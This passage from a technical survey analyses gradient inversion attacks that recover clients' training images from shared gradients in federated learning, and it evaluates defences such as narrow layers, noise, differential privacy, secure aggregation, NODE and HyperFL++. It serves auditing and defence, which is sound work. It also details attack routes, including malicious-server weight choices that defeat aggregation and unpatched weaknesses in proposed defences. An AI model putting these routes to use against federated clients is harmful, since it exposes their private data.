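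Recovered features can also have a substantial error despite a high cosine similarity to the true features. At a similarity of 0.984, the error is at least 18% of the true features' length, and at 0.998 it is at least 6%. An error of either size would make the recovered features a poor starting point for the layer-by-layer equations.

The SPEAR approach does not extend directly to convolutions. Their gradients are sums over positions, so a single image already acts as a batch of patches. In the three-layer example, the first layer has 12 filters and 256 positions, so its gradient is the same as that of a fully connected layer with 12 units on 256 patches, but SPEAR needs at least as many units as inputs. Pan and colleagues give the related reason that the sums over positions hide the zeros that would show which units each image activated.

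Exact recovery at the fully connected layer could still be a starting point. SPEAR recovers that layer's input and output gradient for every image, so an observer could start a separate recursion for each image and link them through the averaged gradient equations. None of these papers tests this, and it would work only where the layers have enough equations for the whole batch.

Malicious servers can avoid the problem by setting the convolutional weights so that the image passes unchanged to the fully connected layer, as some earlier attacks did, according to *ARES*. This requires non-negative pixel values, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

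No published attack appears to let an honest-but-curious server recover a batch exactly through ordinary convolutional layers. R-CONV++ comes closest, but its candidates are only approximately pure. It also requires invertible activations, layers that do not shrink the image, and a batch in which few images share a label.

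## Changing the network or the gradient to limit recovery

An auditor who finds that a network leaks its training images can recommend changing the architecture so that the observer has too few equations to recover the images, or protecting the gradient before the client sends it. Much of the advice on architecture was published without tests, and most of the existing tests use gradient matching instead of the layer-by-layer recursion.

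### Cutting a skip connection

In the main experiment on architecture, Zhu and Blaschko trained a narrow ResNet-18, a residual network with eight blocks, on CIFAR-10, along with two variants that each lacked one skip connection. They then ran the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues on all three networks. Removing the skip connection around the third block substantially raised their rank analysis index and nearly tripled the attack's MSE. Removing the one around the eighth block left the index unchanged and hardly affected the MSE. Both variants were at least as accurate as the original network.

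The third block matters because it has more equations than unknowns only with its skip connection. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this is the first block that shrinks the image. At this network's width, its input has 16,384 entries. By the condition given earlier, the block supplies 17,408 equations with the skip connection, but without it the block's first layer supplies only 12,800. The eighth block has 2,048 input entries and over 147,000 weights per layer, so it has plenty of equations with or without the skip connection.

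By the same count, full recovery is still possible after the cut. The network's first layer expands 3,072 values to 16,384, adding 13,312 virtual constraints, far more than the 3,584 missing equations. The index rises from about −13,700 to −9,700, still well below zero. The larger error may come from a harder search, since skip connections also help the optimiser. Cutting the eighth block's connection as a control does not rule this out, because that block is at the other end of the network. The second block's connection would have been a better control, because it is close to the third block and cutting it leaves the index unchanged.

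Zhu and Blaschko repeated the test on ResNet-101.

| Skip connection removed | Accuracy | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04% | 0.96 |
| Third block | 90.36% | 1.8 |
| First block | 90.16% | 1.3 |

The index was about −14,000 for all three networks, so it cannot explain the differences. It depends only on the worst-constrained layer, which here is probably the first. A cut elsewhere changes the index only if it leaves a block even worse constrained than that layer.

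The attack had also largely failed on the original network, where the MSE was 0.96. If the pixels were rescaled to a variance of 1, as is common, always guessing the average image would give an MSE of about 1. The increase to 1.8 would then be from one failed recovery to another.

Both experiments test whether rank analysis predicts the success of gradient matching, and the ResNet-18 result is moderate evidence that it does. Neither experiment used R-GAP.

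### Narrower layers, pooling and smooth activations

Chen and Campbell advise against networks whose early layers greatly expand the image and whose later layers shrink it again. This can conflict with their advice to choose a low $c(\mathcal{M})$. Of the two CNN4 variants, the one with the wider first layer had the lower $c(\mathcal{M})$ but leaked more, so an auditor should follow the advice about width instead. The measured errors are averages over only two images. They also show reconstructions of one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but all their networks are small, and the results do not show how much accuracy a narrower network would lose.

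The most reliable place to remove equations is the first layer, because no attack can recover what is missing there from the gradient alone. But the layer must be very narrow. A standard ResNet for 224×224 colour images starts with 64 filters of 7×7 and stride 2. With an invertible activation, twelve such filters would supply enough equations. Eleven would leave the system about 11,000 equations short of the 150,528 unknowns, or only 7%, so the observer could probably still recover a recognisable picture. If ReLU sets half the outputs to zero, the layer can have up to 23 filters and still supply too few equations.

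Eltaras and colleagues also identify the number of filters as the main way to control leakage, but their formulas undercount the equations, so a designer who relied on the formulas could leave too many filters in the network. They recommend max-pooling and the activation functions GELU and SiLU. All three obstruct the recursion for the reasons given earlier, but Eltaras and colleagues did not test them as defences.

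Gradient matching does not need to invert any of these components. GELU and SiLU are also smooth, which removes one difficulty that ReLU creates for the search. Replacing ReLU with GELU could therefore block R-CONV but make gradient matching easier.

A rank-deficient later layer carries the same risk. The one in CNN6-d made R-GAP fail on CIFAR-10 but hardly affected DLG. An auditor should test any change to the architecture with both recursive and optimization-based attacks.

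### Adding noise to the gradient

When a client adds noise to the weight gradient, the pseudo-inverse magnifies it by up to $1/s_{\min}$, as in the error bound for a single layer. The protection therefore depends on the layer's conditioning. In the four-entry layer, the same noise may have almost no effect on the recovery or ruin it, depending on $\delta$. Noise in a later layer's gradient also changes the equations for the earlier layers.

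An auditor should not rely on this magnification, because an observer can limit it by damping the solution or using an image prior.

Wider layers weaken the protection because they give the observer more noisy equations for the same unknowns. If 16 equations measure a pixel equally well and their noise is independent, least squares reduces the error to a quarter of the error from one equation. The error falls less if widening the network also shrinks the output gradients, because each equation then has a weaker signal but the same noise.

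Zhu and Blaschko's tests with noisy gradients show this effect. They add that widening only some layers may not help, because the worst-constrained layer can stay the same. Narrowing a layer that already has plenty of equations is also a poor defence.

Adding noise is unlikely to lower $c(\mathcal{M})$, though Chen and Campbell suggest adding enough to do so. Their score depends on the rank of $A$. Noise in the weight gradient changes the right-hand side of the equations, which doesn't affect the rank. If noise also reaches the observer's estimate of $\delta$, it changes $A$, but random changes to a matrix almost never lower its rank. The score therefore can't be used to decide how much noise a client needs.

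Bouros and Liavas measured how much noise their attack can tolerate on batches of 32 images. They clipped each image's gradient to a maximum length of 1, then added Gaussian noise. Some images remained recognisable on a three-layer fully connected network when the noise had about as much energy as the clipped gradient (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0 dB), and on VGG-16 when it had about 32 times as much (about −15 dB).

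VGG-16's size probably explains part of this difference. The ratio includes noise in all of the network's roughly 138 million weights. Small changes to 32 photographs can change the gradient in at most 4.8 million independent directions, so noise in the other directions does not look like a change to the images. An auditor therefore cannot use the total amount of noise to judge how well the images are protected.

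Bouros and Liavas added noise only when collecting gradients from already trained models, so their results do not show how much the noise would reduce accuracy if it were added during training.

### What differential privacy and secure aggregation guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what the client sends. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

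$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a very small probability. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. To protect against a curious server, the client must add the noise before sending the gradient.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds against every attack, whatever the observer already knows. A rank deficiency gives no such guarantee, because it hides only the image's component in the null space and reveals the rest exactly. An observer who suspects that the client used a particular image can also compute that image's gradient and check whether it matches the one the client shared. Differential privacy also limits what the observer can learn from this check.

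Noise can stop known attacks without giving a useful privacy guarantee. Bouros and Liavas could still recognise some images recovered from the fully connected network when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0046 times the clipping limit. For a single step, this corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of over 20,000, which is practically no guarantee. They acknowledge that the formal protection may be weak at the noise levels they tested.

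A meaningful privacy guarantee can reduce accuracy substantially. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, trained small convolutional networks with three differentially private methods at $\varepsilon=4$. With 20 clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to between 29% and 52%. On single images, the cosine attack's PSNR fell from 16.2 dB to between 7.9 and 9.8 dB, and the reconstructions became unrecognisable.

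Secure aggregation hides individual gradients without making them less accurate. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the server adds the gradients, so the server can recover only their sum.

That sum is still the exact gradient of a larger batch, so if 100 clients each use one image, the server receives the gradient of a batch of 100. The larger batch makes recovery through convolutional layers much harder, but methods such as SPEAR++ may still work if the network starts with a wide fully connected layer. Secure aggregation can also fail if the server is malicious. *ARES* describes how such a server can send different weights to different clients so that their gradients do not mix.

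### Defences tested in 2026

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compares several defences on ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations and batches of 16 images. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the structural similarity (SSIM) of the images recovered by two attacks. CI-Net is a newer attack that uses a generative network.

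| Defence | Accuracy | Cosine attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pruning | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The weaker noise lowered accuracy by four percentage points but left both attacks almost as effective as before. Pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, stopped the older cosine attack but not CI-Net, so an auditor who tried only the cosine attack would have overestimated the protection.

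Pruning may also do little against the layer-by-layer method. It removes some gradient equations but leaves the rest exact, and the observer can ignore any equation whose right-hand side is zero. A late layer with 512 filters of 3×3 and a 7×7 input has 4,608 gradient equations per channel. If pruning removed 90% of them, about 460 would remain for the channel's 49 unknowns. Ren and Zhang did not test this kind of attack.

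NODE, their own method, adds random noise at right angles to the true gradient $g$. The client sends $g'=g+n$, where the length of the noise $n$ is a fixed multiple of the length of $g$. The cosine of the angle between $g$ and $g'$ is therefore always the same. When the cosine is 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. In these tests, NODE gave a better combination of accuracy and protection than DP-SGD.

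Ren and Zhang claim that NODE also has the same differential privacy guarantee as DP-SGD under a mild assumption, but this is incorrect. Because the noise is exactly perpendicular to $g$, the true gradient always satisfies

$$g'\cdot g=\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

An observer can compute the gradient of a suspected image or batch and check this equation. The true data always satisfy it, while other data almost never do. Differential privacy is meant to prevent such a reliable check. The proof compares only the amount of noise in the two methods and does not account for the fixed angle.

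Their other safety result has a more limited flaw. They prove that the reconstruction error is at least the length of the noise divided by a constant that measures how strongly the gradient can respond to a change in the image. The proof assumes that some image produces the noisy gradient exactly. When the network has far more weights than pixels, such an image almost never exists, so the observer looks for the image whose gradient is closest, which discards much of the noise. The true error can therefore be well below their bound.

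Guo and colleagues propose a different defence, HyperFL++, in which each client keeps its final classifier private. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the weights of the convolutional layers from a private list of numbers, and the client shares only the hypernetwork's weights. On CIFAR-10, the cosine attack's reconstructions had a PSNR of 8.3 dB, about as low as with differential privacy. They report higher accuracy than ordinary federated learning in most tests. Some of that gain probably comes from personalising each client's model, since two similar methods without the privacy protection also improved accuracy in most tests.

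The design removes the starting point of the layer-by-layer method, because the observer never receives the classifier or its gradient. However, it may hide less than Guo and colleagues suggest. Without their compression step, the hypernetwork's last layer is fully connected and outputs the convolutional weights. After a single training step, each row of that layer's gradient is then the gradient of the convolutional weights multiplied by one unknown number, so an observer could still recover the convolutional gradient up to scale. The compression and the several rounds of local training make this harder, but Guo and colleagues did not test an attack that exploits this weakness.
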